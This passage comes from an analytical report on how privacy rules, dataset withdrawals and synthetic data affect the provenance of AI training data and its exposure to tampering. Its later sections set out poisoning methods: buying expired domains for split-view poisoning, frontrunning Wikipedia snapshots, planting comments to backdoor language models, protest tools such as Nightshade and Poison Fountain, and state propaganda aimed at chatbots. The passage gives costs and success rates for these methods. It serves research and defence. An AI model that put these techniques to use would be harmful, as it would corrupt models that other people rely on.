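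Careful developers therefore lose more data to the restrictions than careless ones do. A developer that ignores robots.txt has as many pages as before, but they include pages it would rather not list in a public summary of its training data, which makes the data harder to trace.

### Firms' data storage after the GDPR

To isolate the effect of a privacy law, economists need firms that the law covers and similar firms that it doesn't. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024 working paper, revised February 2026) uses a large cloud-computing provider's records to compare about 16,000 EU firms with about 16,000 American ones. Each firm used data centres on only one side of the Atlantic, so it was reasonably clear whether the GDPR applied to it.

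Demirer and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups changed over time. They used American firms from the same industries, with similar earlier cloud use, to estimate how EU firms would have changed without the GDPR. Comparing EU firms only with themselves before and after 2018 would have mixed the law's effect with everything else that happened to cloud computing in those years. The two groups followed similar trends before the GDPR, so it is plausible that they would have continued to do so without it.

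In the second year after the law took effect, EU firms stored about 23% less data than the comparison predicted and used about 14% less computation (25.7% and 15.4% as differences in logarithms). Deleting unused files would hardly have reduced computation, so the firms seem to have given up some data that they were working with.

Demirer and colleagues tested several other explanations. The results were similar for firms that used only this cloud provider, which suggests that EU firms were not just moving their data to another one. The same pattern appeared among start-ups, which rarely have many machines of their own to move data onto. Cloud storage prices also did not diverge between the two regions.

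Manufacturers reduced their storage most, by about 40%, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other service firms. This is surprising if the law only made firms delete customer data, because manufacturers presumably hold less of it. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could do without data more easily, or that they had less sophisticated systems and found it simplest to hold less. Under the second explanation, firms would be overcautious, dropping lawful data because sorting it is too much trouble.

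Storage can fall in relative terms without firms deleting anything. Demirer and colleagues point out that EU storage may just have grown more slowly. For example, if American firms doubled their storage, comparable EU firms that ended up 23% below them would still have increased theirs by about 55%.

The figures are even weaker evidence about training data. Demirer and colleagues could see how many gigabytes a firm stored, but not what the data contained or how the firm used it. A firm could reduce its storage by deleting security footage while keeping every labelled scan it owned. The main analysis also excludes multinationals, which include the largest AI developers, and ends in March 2020, before the boom in generative AI. The study is good evidence that a privacy law can make ordinary firms store less data, but it doesn't show that the GDPR cut AI training data by a quarter.

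### Who is missing when patients must consent

The hospital with too few lung scans mainly needs to know how many patients would agree to let researchers use their records. Researchers commonly ask in one of two ways: opt-in, where they may use a record only if the patient says yes, or opt-out, where they may use it unless the patient says no. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which researchers wanted to reuse health records.

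In the 13 studies that used only opt-in, 84% of people agreed overall. That average isn't very informative, because two large American studies account for about two-thirds of the people and rates in individual studies ranged from 19% to 99%. The rate depended heavily on how researchers asked, with about 86% of people agreeing when asked aloud but only 57% when asked by post.

Only one of the studies compared opt-in and opt-out consent directly. Berry, Ryan and colleagues (2011) describe its design in *A randomised controlled trial to compare opt-in and opt-out parental consent*. The researchers wanted to link children's vaccination records with hospital records to look for side effects. Six weeks after women gave birth at a South Australian hospital, the researchers sent each of them an opt-in or opt-out form, chosen at random. Consent was 21% with the opt-in form and 96% with the opt-out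 form.

Mothers were randomly assigned to the opt-in or opt-out form, so both groups probably held similar views. Only 4% of the opt-out group objected, although some reluctant mothers may not have got round to objecting. Most of the 79% missing from the opt-in group therefore probably had no strong objection to sharing their data and just never returned the form.

The people who drop out also differ from those who stay. In the studies that found differences, people who opted in tended to have more education, higher incomes and better health. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, about 10% of patients with invasive cancer did not consent. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of patients outside the registry, compared with 3% of those in it. Some patients outside the registry may never have received the consent forms, perhaps because doctors were reluctant to raise the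 subject with very sick people. If the same thing happened with lung scans, the hospital's model would be trained on too few advanced cancers.

Opt-out systems lose far fewer records. Patients in England can refuse any use of their health data beyond their own care. According to *NHS national data opt-outs*, the share who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97% in a single month in 2021, when the government was planning a central database of family doctors' records. According to *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, the share had reached 5.6% nationally by July 2025 and about 7% in the London area that supplied a new dataset for diagnosing eye disease, which excludes all patients who opted out. The losses are small but not random, since more women than men had opted out (6.2% against 4.9%).

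The choice between opt-in and opt-out mostly affects the proportion of records that are poisoned. Suppose an insider has put 20 altered scans into an archive of 10,000, or 0.2% of the records. If a postal opt-in shrinks the archive to 2,100 and all the altered scans remain, their share rises to almost 1%. Under a national opt-out like England's, it would barely change.

### What developers used instead

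These studies don't track what data developers used in place of the data they lost, so they don't measure substitution, the second step in the argument.

The closest evidence is on how the contents of web collections have changed. Longpre and colleagues expected crawlers that obey robots.txt to collect less text from news sites and forums and more from shops and organisations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text, and found that the share from news outlets with a strong factual record had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. These outlets are much more likely to block crawlers, with 55% barring GPTBot compared with under 4% of outlets with a poor record. The gap may also be growing. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept blocking more crawlers between September 2023 and May 2025, while misinformation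 sites mostly did not.

A change in a collection's contents does not prove that anyone replaced one source with another. The news share was tiny to begin with, and blocking may not explain all of the decline. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a general loss of educational quality in FineWeb and found a slight improvement. A site with poor journalism isn't necessarily easier for an outsider to tamper with.

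The storage figures are weak evidence in the other direction. If EU firms had replaced all the data they gave up with bought or downloaded data, and kept it in the same cloud, their storage would not have fallen relative to that of American firms. Some probably used less data, like the hospital that trains on fewer scans.

When developers replace a source, the new one may be easier to trace. A newspaper archive that OpenAI licenses comes with a contract and a known supplier, while an anonymous web page collected by a crawler has neither. To measure how often developers choose licensed data over brokers, old copies or synthetic records, researchers would need inventories of the same company's training data from before and after a restriction. Outsiders can rarely inspect those inventories.

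## Case histories: face datasets that were withdrawn, copied and replaced

Academic researchers, unlike most companies, usually name their training data in their papers, so readers can trace the use of a face dataset after its makers withdraw it and see what researchers used instead. The best-documented example is MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs that Microsoft researchers gathered from the web and released in 2016.

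### MS-Celeb-1M and its withdrawal

Microsoft's researchers argued that recognising celebrities, unlike recognising private people, was of public interest. Their licence allowed only non-commercial research and barred users from sharing the photographs or anything derived from them. In 2019, researchers and journalists reported that many of the "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people, that nobody had asked for their consent, and that companies tied to mass surveillance had used the photographs in published research.

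Microsoft took the dataset down that year, in April according to *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), or in June according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). The only explanation it gave, to the *Financial Times*, was that "the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues still count the removal as a response to criticism, because it came within days of a critical report and because data isn't commonly deleted when a competition ends. Their interpretation seems right, but neither account mentions an order from a court or regulator, so the case is better evidence of what happens to withdrawn data than of the effects of privacy law.

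Many other face datasets have also been withdrawn. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 collections of real faces used for training. Three belonged to companies that never released them, and ten of the other 13 were no longer available from their makers in 2025.

Peng and colleagues put the number of people in MS-Celeb-1M at about 10,000, while the 2025 review puts it at about 100,000. The larger figure must be closer, because one cleaned-up copy, MS1MV2, contains about 85,000 people.

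### Tracing the copies

To find out who still used the photographs, Peng and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M. They searched the text of those papers for derived datasets, such as cropped or cleaned versions. They also collected the papers that cited the most popular of these, because a researcher who downloads a cleaned version may cite only the people who cleaned it. The search produced 1,404 papers. Peng read a sample of 276 and recorded which ones had actually used the data.

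The answer was 179. The sample contained 54 uses in papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawal, so the whole collection probably contained about 270. Of the 54, only 11 involved the original dataset, while 17 involved derived datasets and 26 involved models already trained on the photographs. A developer who downloads one of those models never handles the photographs, but the model still depends on them.

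Some of the 2020 papers were probably in progress or under review when Microsoft removed the data, so not all of these researchers ignored the withdrawal. But Peng and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the count excludes use outside published research and any derived datasets they missed.

The photographs were easy to find. Academic Torrents and Archive.org hosted copies, and five derived datasets still offered original images. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 20 repositories offered models trained on the photographs. Few of these repositories repeated Microsoft's conditions. Of the 21 that Peng and colleagues originally identified, three restricted commercial use, nine had licences that allowed it, and nine had no licence.

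The more reputable sources included a research group at Imperial College London, which offered a cleaned version as training data for a competition at a major computer vision conference in 2019. The 2020 study that dates the withdrawal to June used this version in its experiments.

People still use the data. The 2025 review lists MS1MV2 as available, with 5.8 million images, and uses a model trained on it to measure other datasets. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, July 2026) compares 24 face-recognition models, several of which were trained on MS1MV2 or a later version, MS1MV3.

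DukeMTMC is a set of surveillance videos of people on Duke University's campus. One of its creators apologised in the student newspaper in 2019 for breaking the university's research ethics guidelines. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 later papers that used the data. In their sample of papers from 2020, 72 of 73 uses were of derived datasets, which the original creators didn't control.

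Withdrawal pushed some people towards other data. Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations* reports a talk by the researcher Adam Harvey, who said the organisers of a 2019 conference event replaced DukeMTMC, because of its uncertain legal status, with a dataset collected in China. The article's account of whether the event was cancelled is confused, so this is weak evidence, but it is a rare report of a direct substitution.

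### What withdrawal does to provenance

When Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, it also removed the official documentation. By 2021 the dataset's website contained only filler text, and the licence survived only in a web archive. Anyone who found a mislabelled or suspicious photograph had no official version to check it against and no maintainer to publish a correction. Microsoft never asked people to stop using the data, whereas when Tiny Images was withdrawn, its creators asked users to stop using it and delete their copies.

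Peng and colleagues reproduce a post from a Reddit user who was looking for the original MS-Celeb-1M and had found a copy on Academic Torrents. The user complained that it wasn't the original, because someone had already cropped or aligned the faces. The change was probably harmless, since cropping faces is routine preparation for training, but the copy kept the original name, so the user couldn't tell from the name that the images had been altered.

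Research papers don't always specify which version of a dataset they used. One paper in the sample describes its data only as "a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M", and at least five such versions exist. Peng and colleagues studied three datasets and could not work out what data a paper had used in 42 of 446 cases. None of the 38 original and derived datasets had a permanent identifier such as a DOI, the code that journals use to identify articles.

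An attacker could exploit this by altering some photographs and posting the result as another cleaned version. Cleaned versions are supposed to differ from the original, so a user who noticed a difference would have no obvious reason to be suspicious. Peng and colleagues didn't test the copies for tampering, and there seems to be no public report of a poisoned copy of MS-Celeb-1M. A laboratory that still holds a download from before 2019 could check for one by comparing its files with those in circulation. Copies of the image files are at least safe from split-view poisoning, because they don't depend on web addresses that can expire.

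### Photographs from brokers

A developer who doesn't want to use unofficial copies can license photographs instead. In 2024 the photo-hosting site Photobucket told Reuters that it was in talks with several technology companies to license its 13 billion photographs and videos for training AI. Users sued that December, alleging that Photobucket planned to let buyers extract biometric data from their pictures and that it treated inactive users who ignored its emails as having agreed.

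Such a licence names the supplier, but the supplier may know little about the pictures. A hosting site can usually identify the account that uploaded a photograph, but not necessarily the people in it, and the account holder may have copied it from elsewhere. There doesn't seem to be any public count of how many face-recognition developers buy data this way, or any audit of what they receive.

### Synthetic faces

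Researchers have studied synthetic data more than any other replacement. A generator produces perhaps 50 pictures of each of 10,000 invented people, varying the pose, lighting and expression, and a recognition model learns to tell these people apart. Researchers then run the model on five standard tests, which measure how often it correctly identifies whether two photographs of real people show the same person. Half the pairs match, so guessing would score about 50%.

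In their review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues compile published results for models with the same basic design (ResNet-50). The usual point of comparison is CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real photographs that researchers collected from the film database IMDb without the subjects' consent.

| Training data | Kind of faces | Images | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 494,000 | 94.70% |
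| VariFace | Synthetic | 500,000 | 94.11% |
| MorphFace | Synthetic | 500,000 | 93.32% |
| IDiff-Face | Synthetic | 500,000 | 88.20% |
| DigiFace-1M | Synthetic | 500,000 | 83.45% |
| VariFace, large version | Synthetic | 6 million | 95.67% |

A model trained on VariFace, the best synthetic set, is nearly as accurate as one trained on the real photographs in CASIA-WebFace when the two sets are the same size, and more accurate when VariFace is twelve times larger. But CASIA-WebFace is easy to match, because it dates from 2014 and is small by current standards. On the three tests for which the review compares more datasets, a model trained on the large version of VariFace scored 97.22%, while one trained on MS1MV2, a copy of the data that Microsoft withdrew, scored 98.66%. The VariFace model therefore made about twice as many errors. VariFace's images also remain private, so outsiders can't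 inspect them.

Small differences between these scores don't mean much, because training methods vary and most of the scores were reported by the teams that built the datasets. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) reports 95.99% on the five tests for the synthetic set Arc2Face, compared with 93.14% in the review. It reports 82.87% for IDiff-Face, which is lower than the review's figure. Both gaps are larger than the gap between VariFace and CASIA-WebFace. The comparative study also found that WebFace4M, a larger set of real photographs, still produced the best model. On three harder tests, the Arc2Face model averaged only 79.47%.

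The generators have improved since then. IDPerturb (2026) slightly changes the numerical description of a face before generating each picture, so that pictures of the same invented person vary more. Models trained on its faces outperform those trained on CASIA-WebFace. SteerFace (2026) makes similar changes during the generator's training, and reports better recognition and fewer visual flaws than IDPerturb in the same set-up.

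Researchers still test these models on real faces. In the July 2026 study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined whether synthetic test sets could replace real ones. The 24 models' rankings on the two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, were nearly the same as on real test sets. Their rankings on ControlFace10k, which was designed specifically for testing, tended to be reversed.

### The real photographs behind synthetic faces

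Synthetic face datasets still depend on real photographs, because the generator has to learn what faces look like. Many generators also use templates from a face-recognition system, itself trained on real faces, to keep an invented person recognisable from one picture to the next. A synthetic dataset can therefore depend on two collections of real people's photographs, and its makers may emphasise only the less controversial one.

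*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) lists the collections used to train the generator and the face recognition system behind each of nine synthetic datasets. IDiff-Face's generator was trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 Flickr photographs under permissive licences. The photographers granted those licences and may not have asked the people in the pictures. IDiff-Face's recognition system was trained on MS1MV2, which derives from the face collection that Microsoft withdrew in 2019. Researchers now use IDiff-Face to avoid such collections, yet it was made partly with one. HyperFace, another synthetic dataset, also relies partly on MS1MV2.

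A developer who trains on IDiff-Face can name the people who made it and download it from them, so its provenance is clearer than that of a torrent. But to find out whether anyone had tampered with the photographs behind it, the developer would have to investigate both FFHQ and an unofficial descendant of MS-Celeb-1M. Tampering with those photographs might also affect the generated faces in ways that nobody could see by looking at them.

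### Whether synthetic faces reproduce real people

If a generator copies people from its training photographs, its output may still be personal data. In their October 2026 preprint, Borsukiewicz and colleagues show that such copying can't be measured reliably by counting how many generated faces a recognition system matches to someone in a real dataset. They set their systems to wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people, a standard that the European border agency Frontex recommends. Practically every generated face then matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, even when its generator had never used that dataset.

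Chance alone could explain this, because comparing one face with 494,000 photographs at that error rate should produce nearly 500 false matches. The results also depended heavily on the recognition system. One matched 0.3% of HyperFace's images to CelebA, a dataset of real faces, while another matched 97.4%.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a different measure, which averages results from five systems. The systems measure how closely each person, invented or real, resembles their nearest match among the other real people. The score is the percentage probability that a randomly chosen invented person has a closer match than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 50 means that invented people look no more like real people than real people look like each other, and a score well above 50 suggests copying.

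Three of the nine datasets scored above 50 against real photographs their makers had used. IDNet scored 57.1 and SFace2 68.5 against CASIA-WebFace, and CemiFace scored 93.3 against WebFace4M.

When the researchers looked at individual pictures, they found that CemiFace contained photographs of real people. Each of its 10,000 invented people has 55 images, and the last five are copies of a real photograph, for a total of about 50,000 copies. Removing them hardly changed CemiFace's score, which was still 89, so the generated pictures also resemble real people too closely.

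In their 2025 review, several of the same researchers had already noticed the repeated files in CemiFace, but described them as deliberate label noise. CemiFace was well known and anyone could download it, yet nobody reported for about two years that roughly 9% of its "synthetic" images were real. Its makers probably weren't hiding anything, since they borrowed the idea of repeating images from an earlier dataset that repeated generated ones. But experts missed 50,000 real photographs in a synthetic dataset, so they could presumably also miss a few altered images.

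The results for the other six datasets are more reassuring because their generated faces generally blend several people instead of copying one. The ten real photographs closest to a generated face typically show six to eight different people.

In the 2025 review, IDiff-Face was suspected of copying because some of its faces looked very similar to people in CASIA-WebFace. In the new study, however, it scored below 50 against all four real datasets. Those datasets did not include MS1MV2, so it is still unknown whether people from MS-Celeb-1M reappear in IDiff-Face.

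### Collections with known contributors

Privacy rules can also lead to better documented data, if developers respond by asking people for consent to use their photographs. Sony AI did this for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, released in 2025. The dataset contains photographs of about 2,000 people who agreed to take part, were paid and can withdraw later. The participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and the dataset also records details of the camera and the scene. If a photograph looked wrong, Sony could in principle trace it to the person who supplied it, which was not possible for most of MS-Celeb-1M even before its withdrawal.

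A paid participant could still send in someone else's picture. The collection is also far too small to replace MS-Celeb-1M, and Sony designed it to test models for bias, not to train them.

Microsoft, which had withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, built the DigiFace-1M training set from 3D scans of 511 consenting people. Software combined features of the scans into 110,000 invented people, added hair, clothes and accessories from a fixed library, and rendered 1.22 million images. Each image is generated from a known invented person, so nobody has to guess its label. Labels were a serious weakness of MS-Celeb-1M.

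DigiFace-1M has these records, but in the review's comparison, a model trained on it made about three times as many errors as one trained on CASIA-WebFace, because the rendered faces look unnatural. Another team later made the faces more realistic by passing them through Arc2Face's generator. The resulting dataset, Digi2Real, raised accuracy from 83.45% to 88.13%. But Arc2Face was trained on WebFace42M, a set of 42 million photographs of celebrities from the web, so the improved faces no longer come only from people who agreed.

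## Field measurements: how open published datasets are to tampering

The surviving copies of MS-Celeb-1M contain the photographs themselves, but many other datasets contain only web addresses and labels, partly for privacy reasons. If someone takes their picture off the web, later users of such a list won't receive it, whereas a dataset of files would still include it. But this works only because the content at an address can change after publication, and an attacker can exploit that too.

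### Expired domains

Website owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what every address on the site returns. A developer who later downloads the dataset gets the new owner's pictures under the old labels. Buying expired domains is one way to carry out split-view poisoning.

The attacker can't edit the labels or add addresses to the list. But in a face dataset the label is a person's name, so any picture the attacker supplies enters the training set as a photograph of that person. The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when.

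In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale that August. They excluded names held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy. Then they calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains, buying those with the most images per dollar first.

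| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
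| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |

An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled a much larger share of the face datasets than of the others, but not a larger number of images. That budget would have covered about 600 photographs in FaceScrub and about 200,000 images in LAION-400M. Controlling 0.01% of any of the datasets would have cost at most $60 a year.

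Carlini and colleagues' measurements don't show whether face data are especially easy to tamper with, because the three face datasets are also the oldest, and older datasets generally had more expired domains. The newest face dataset dates from 2015, and the oldest dataset of ordinary pictures dates from 2018, so no face dataset can be compared with a dataset of ordinary pictures of the same age.

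A dataset's age doesn't fully explain its share of expired domains. COYO-700M is newer than LAION-400M but had twice the share. Collection took nearly a year, and some domains had expired before it finished. On the day of the dataset's release, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

The study also doesn't record why the makers of each face dataset published a list. Some may have worried mainly about copyright, in which case they would have published a list even without privacy law.

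### Who downloads the lists, and what they check

Expired domains would pose little risk if everyone reused old copies of the images, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether people still download from them. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests to them for a year. Their server answered every image request with an error message, so they didn't poison anything.

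The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of its requests also had to be for images in the dataset. Most of the addresses that met these criteria requested the images in the same random order as the dataset's list, so they were almost certainly downloading the dataset.

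More than 800 downloads met these conditions over six months. That is probably an undercount, because it leaves out people who split a download across several internet addresses or fetched only part of a dataset. PubFig still had about 15 downloads a month twelve years after its release. Nobody knows how many of these downloaders trained a model, or how many of those models anyone used.

Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of FaceScrub and PubFig and found that only one per dataset checked the cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a second script. The datasets' makers had included the hashes, which should have made these two the safest of the ten, but they supplied no official download program, so people relied on scripts written by others.

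The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack worked only where standard integrity protections were missing, so it didn't reveal a fundamental flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those protections. Both points seem right, because the weakness has a well-known remedy but most of the people who could apply it hadn't done so.

The simplest remedy would be to publish the images themselves. Carlini and colleagues call this unrealistic for the same financial, privacy and legal reasons that led dataset makers to publish lists instead. Privacy therefore affects security fairly directly here, but it is only one of several obstacles, and publishing hashes avoids the need to release the images.

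### The test with 1,000 replaced images

An attacker who controls 0.05% of a dataset may be unable to change a model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using a model that learns to match pictures with text.

In one test, researchers tried to make a model give a chosen picture the wrong label, such as "apple". They replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples with copies of that picture. All the replaced images were on domains that were available to buy, and the domains needed for all ten labels tested would have cost at most $1,000 in total. The attack worked for 60% of the labels.

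In the other test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe. This worked about 90% of the time (above 90% in the main text, 90% in the appendix), again with 1,000 replaced images per picture, or 0.00025% of the dataset.

These are impressive results for so few images, but the experiment was small. The researchers trained one model and tried ten pictures for each goal, so 60% means six successes. Each success changed the model's answer for one chosen picture, not for apples or faces in general. They didn't test a face-recognition model, so there is evidence that PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face are open to tampering, but not that tampering would affect a model trained on them.

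### Wikipedia snapshots

This kind of weakness can exist without privacy restrictions. Wikipedia's text is public, but the site forbids developers to crawl its live pages and offers them regular snapshots instead. A program makes each snapshot by copying the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page and edit the page just before. The snapshot keeps the edit even if editors soon undo it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

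They estimated from past edits that attackers could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles this way. They could usually predict when the program would reach a page to within about half an hour, and about a third of reversions took more than an hour. Of the 35 other languages they studied, 22 were more exposed than English, with rates of up to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves and acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

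### The search for real attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains for years, so Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had. They looked for domains that had both changed owners and started serving different images since the dataset's release.

The researchers still had the original images for Conceptual Captions 3M. Among domains hosting more than ten images, only one matched the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. An exact file comparison flagged two more domains, but their owners hadn't changed and had only re-encoded the images.

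LAION-400M was much harder to check because so many of its images had changed for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains served at least one altered image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. They could easily have missed a small, careful attack elsewhere in the list. They also don't report searching the three face datasets, which had the highest share of images on expired domains.

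### What has changed since 2023

The domain figures are now out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the makers, who then added image hashes to six of the datasets, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. According to the researchers, LAION-400M's makers kept the check optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

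Nobody seems to have counted the expired domains again. More domains have probably lapsed since 2022, but it's unclear how many developers now check what they download. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers of image models have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so it's also unclear how much the LAION lists still matter.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection. They examine whether an attacker could poison language models through the comment sections of ordinary websites instead.

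Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with invented ones, then ran the copies through software that developers use to prepare training text. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and quality and language filters then kept 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three percentages gives about a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training data.

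At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a collection. Earlier experiments had suggested that 250 could be enough to plant a backdoor, and Graf and colleagues consider targeting that many pages feasible with automated commenting. But they didn't post anything on live sites, and the 3.4% includes pages where moderators or spam filters might have removed the comments, so the estimate is probably too high for a clumsy attacker.

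Comment sections and Wikipedia's snapshots exist for reasons unrelated to privacy law. A developer who avoided address lists entirely would still be exposed to tampering through both.

### Protest poisoning

People who object to AI companies using their work have started to poison it deliberately. In an early example, users of the art site ArtStation protested the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion by uploading images that said "NoAI". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) takes this as a sign that targeted poisoning of image generators is no longer just academic conjecture. The protest shows that some people wanted to spoil the data, but not that the images changed any model.

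Nightshade, a more sophisticated tool from the University of Chicago, alters an artist's picture in ways people can hardly see, so that a model trained on enough such pictures starts to draw the wrong things, such as a handbag when someone asks for a cow. *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, a French article, reports nearly nine million downloads of Nightshade and a related tool, Glaze, which protects an artist's style from imitation. It also describes Silverer, which social media users can apply to their own photographs to prevent deepfakes. Weak privacy protection might itself be a cause of poisoning if people poison pictures because nobody asked for their consent, but nobody seems to have measured how often that is the motive.

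Nightshade downloads are a poor measure of poisoning, because someone may install the tool and never publish an altered picture, and published pictures may never reach a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory work in which fewer than 100 altered images corrupted one prompt in a version of Stable Diffusion. It also cites later work in which simple processing, such as enlarging the images, weakened the protection.

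Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities to find out what opponents of AI do in practice. They identified 3,312 posts about concrete actions against AI, of which 151 concerned data poisoning, excluding most posts about Nightshade, which they classified separately. In anti-AI communities, most posts about poisoning and related tools only discussed them. The researchers also examined 465 full threads about nine tools, including some that detect AI writing. Only 57 of these threads included people claiming to have deployed a tool.

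One of the tools is Poison Fountain, which generates faulty code and text that website owners can feed to AI crawlers. Soon after the launch, Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its makers say on their website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the output of such tools reaches published datasets. They found eight public sites that Reddit users had described as serving it, and searched Common Crawl's records for January to June 2026. Common Crawl had stored 564 different generated documents from three of the sites, all run by the tools' own developers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Most of the rest came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. One Nepenthes page was also in FineWeb,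 the filtered collection of web text.

Common Crawl adds roughly two billion pages a month, so 14 documents is a tiny share. But filters may not stop larger quantities. When Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a standard filter for training data, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. About two-thirds of the code samples they checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic. The filter mainly checks the code's form, so errors that don't affect it get through.

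This is good evidence that protest material can reach public archives and, in one case, a training collection, but there doesn't seem to be a documented case of it changing a model that people use.

### State propaganda in training data

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes on a much larger scale than the protesters. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Alliance cites a NewsGuard test in which chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time, and attributes this to training. But chatbots that search the web could repeat the same claims without having trained on them.

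The network's purpose is also less certain than Poison Fountain's. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" describe getting chatbots to spread propaganda as a "potential intent".

In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for better evidence that models had been trained on propaganda. It found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. To test whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had learned propaganda, the researchers gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it could continue the text.

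They couldn't run this test for the Pravda network, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data. But the model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

This is the strongest evidence so far that state propaganda has entered the training data of a widely available model. It isn't evidence of a successful poisoning attack, because RT may have published the article only for human readers. A model can also memorise an article without repeating its claims when someone asks about the subject. A memorised article is not enough to support DFRLab's claim that training data "has already been compromised".

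Its other tests show that whether a model reproduces a site's text depends heavily on luck and web design. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation's website, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Many sites in a Chinese network load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived pages are empty.

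### False answers that come from search

Several incidents that the press described as poisoning in 2026 probably didn't involve training data. A search tool can pick up a false page within hours of its publication, without any change to the model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July that Google Gemini and other chatbots had cited a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. In both cases a deployed system gave people false or misleading answers, which is more than the protest tools have achieved.

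The remedies differ too. DFRLab notes that a developer can block a bad website from a chatbot's search results at any time. If the model has learned the site's content in training, DFRLab considers retraining the only complete remedy.

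## Controlled experiments: how much poison is needed when data are scarce

When privacy rules shrink a dataset, any poison left in it makes up a larger share of the data. By poisoning their own training data, researchers can test whether this larger share helps the attacker.

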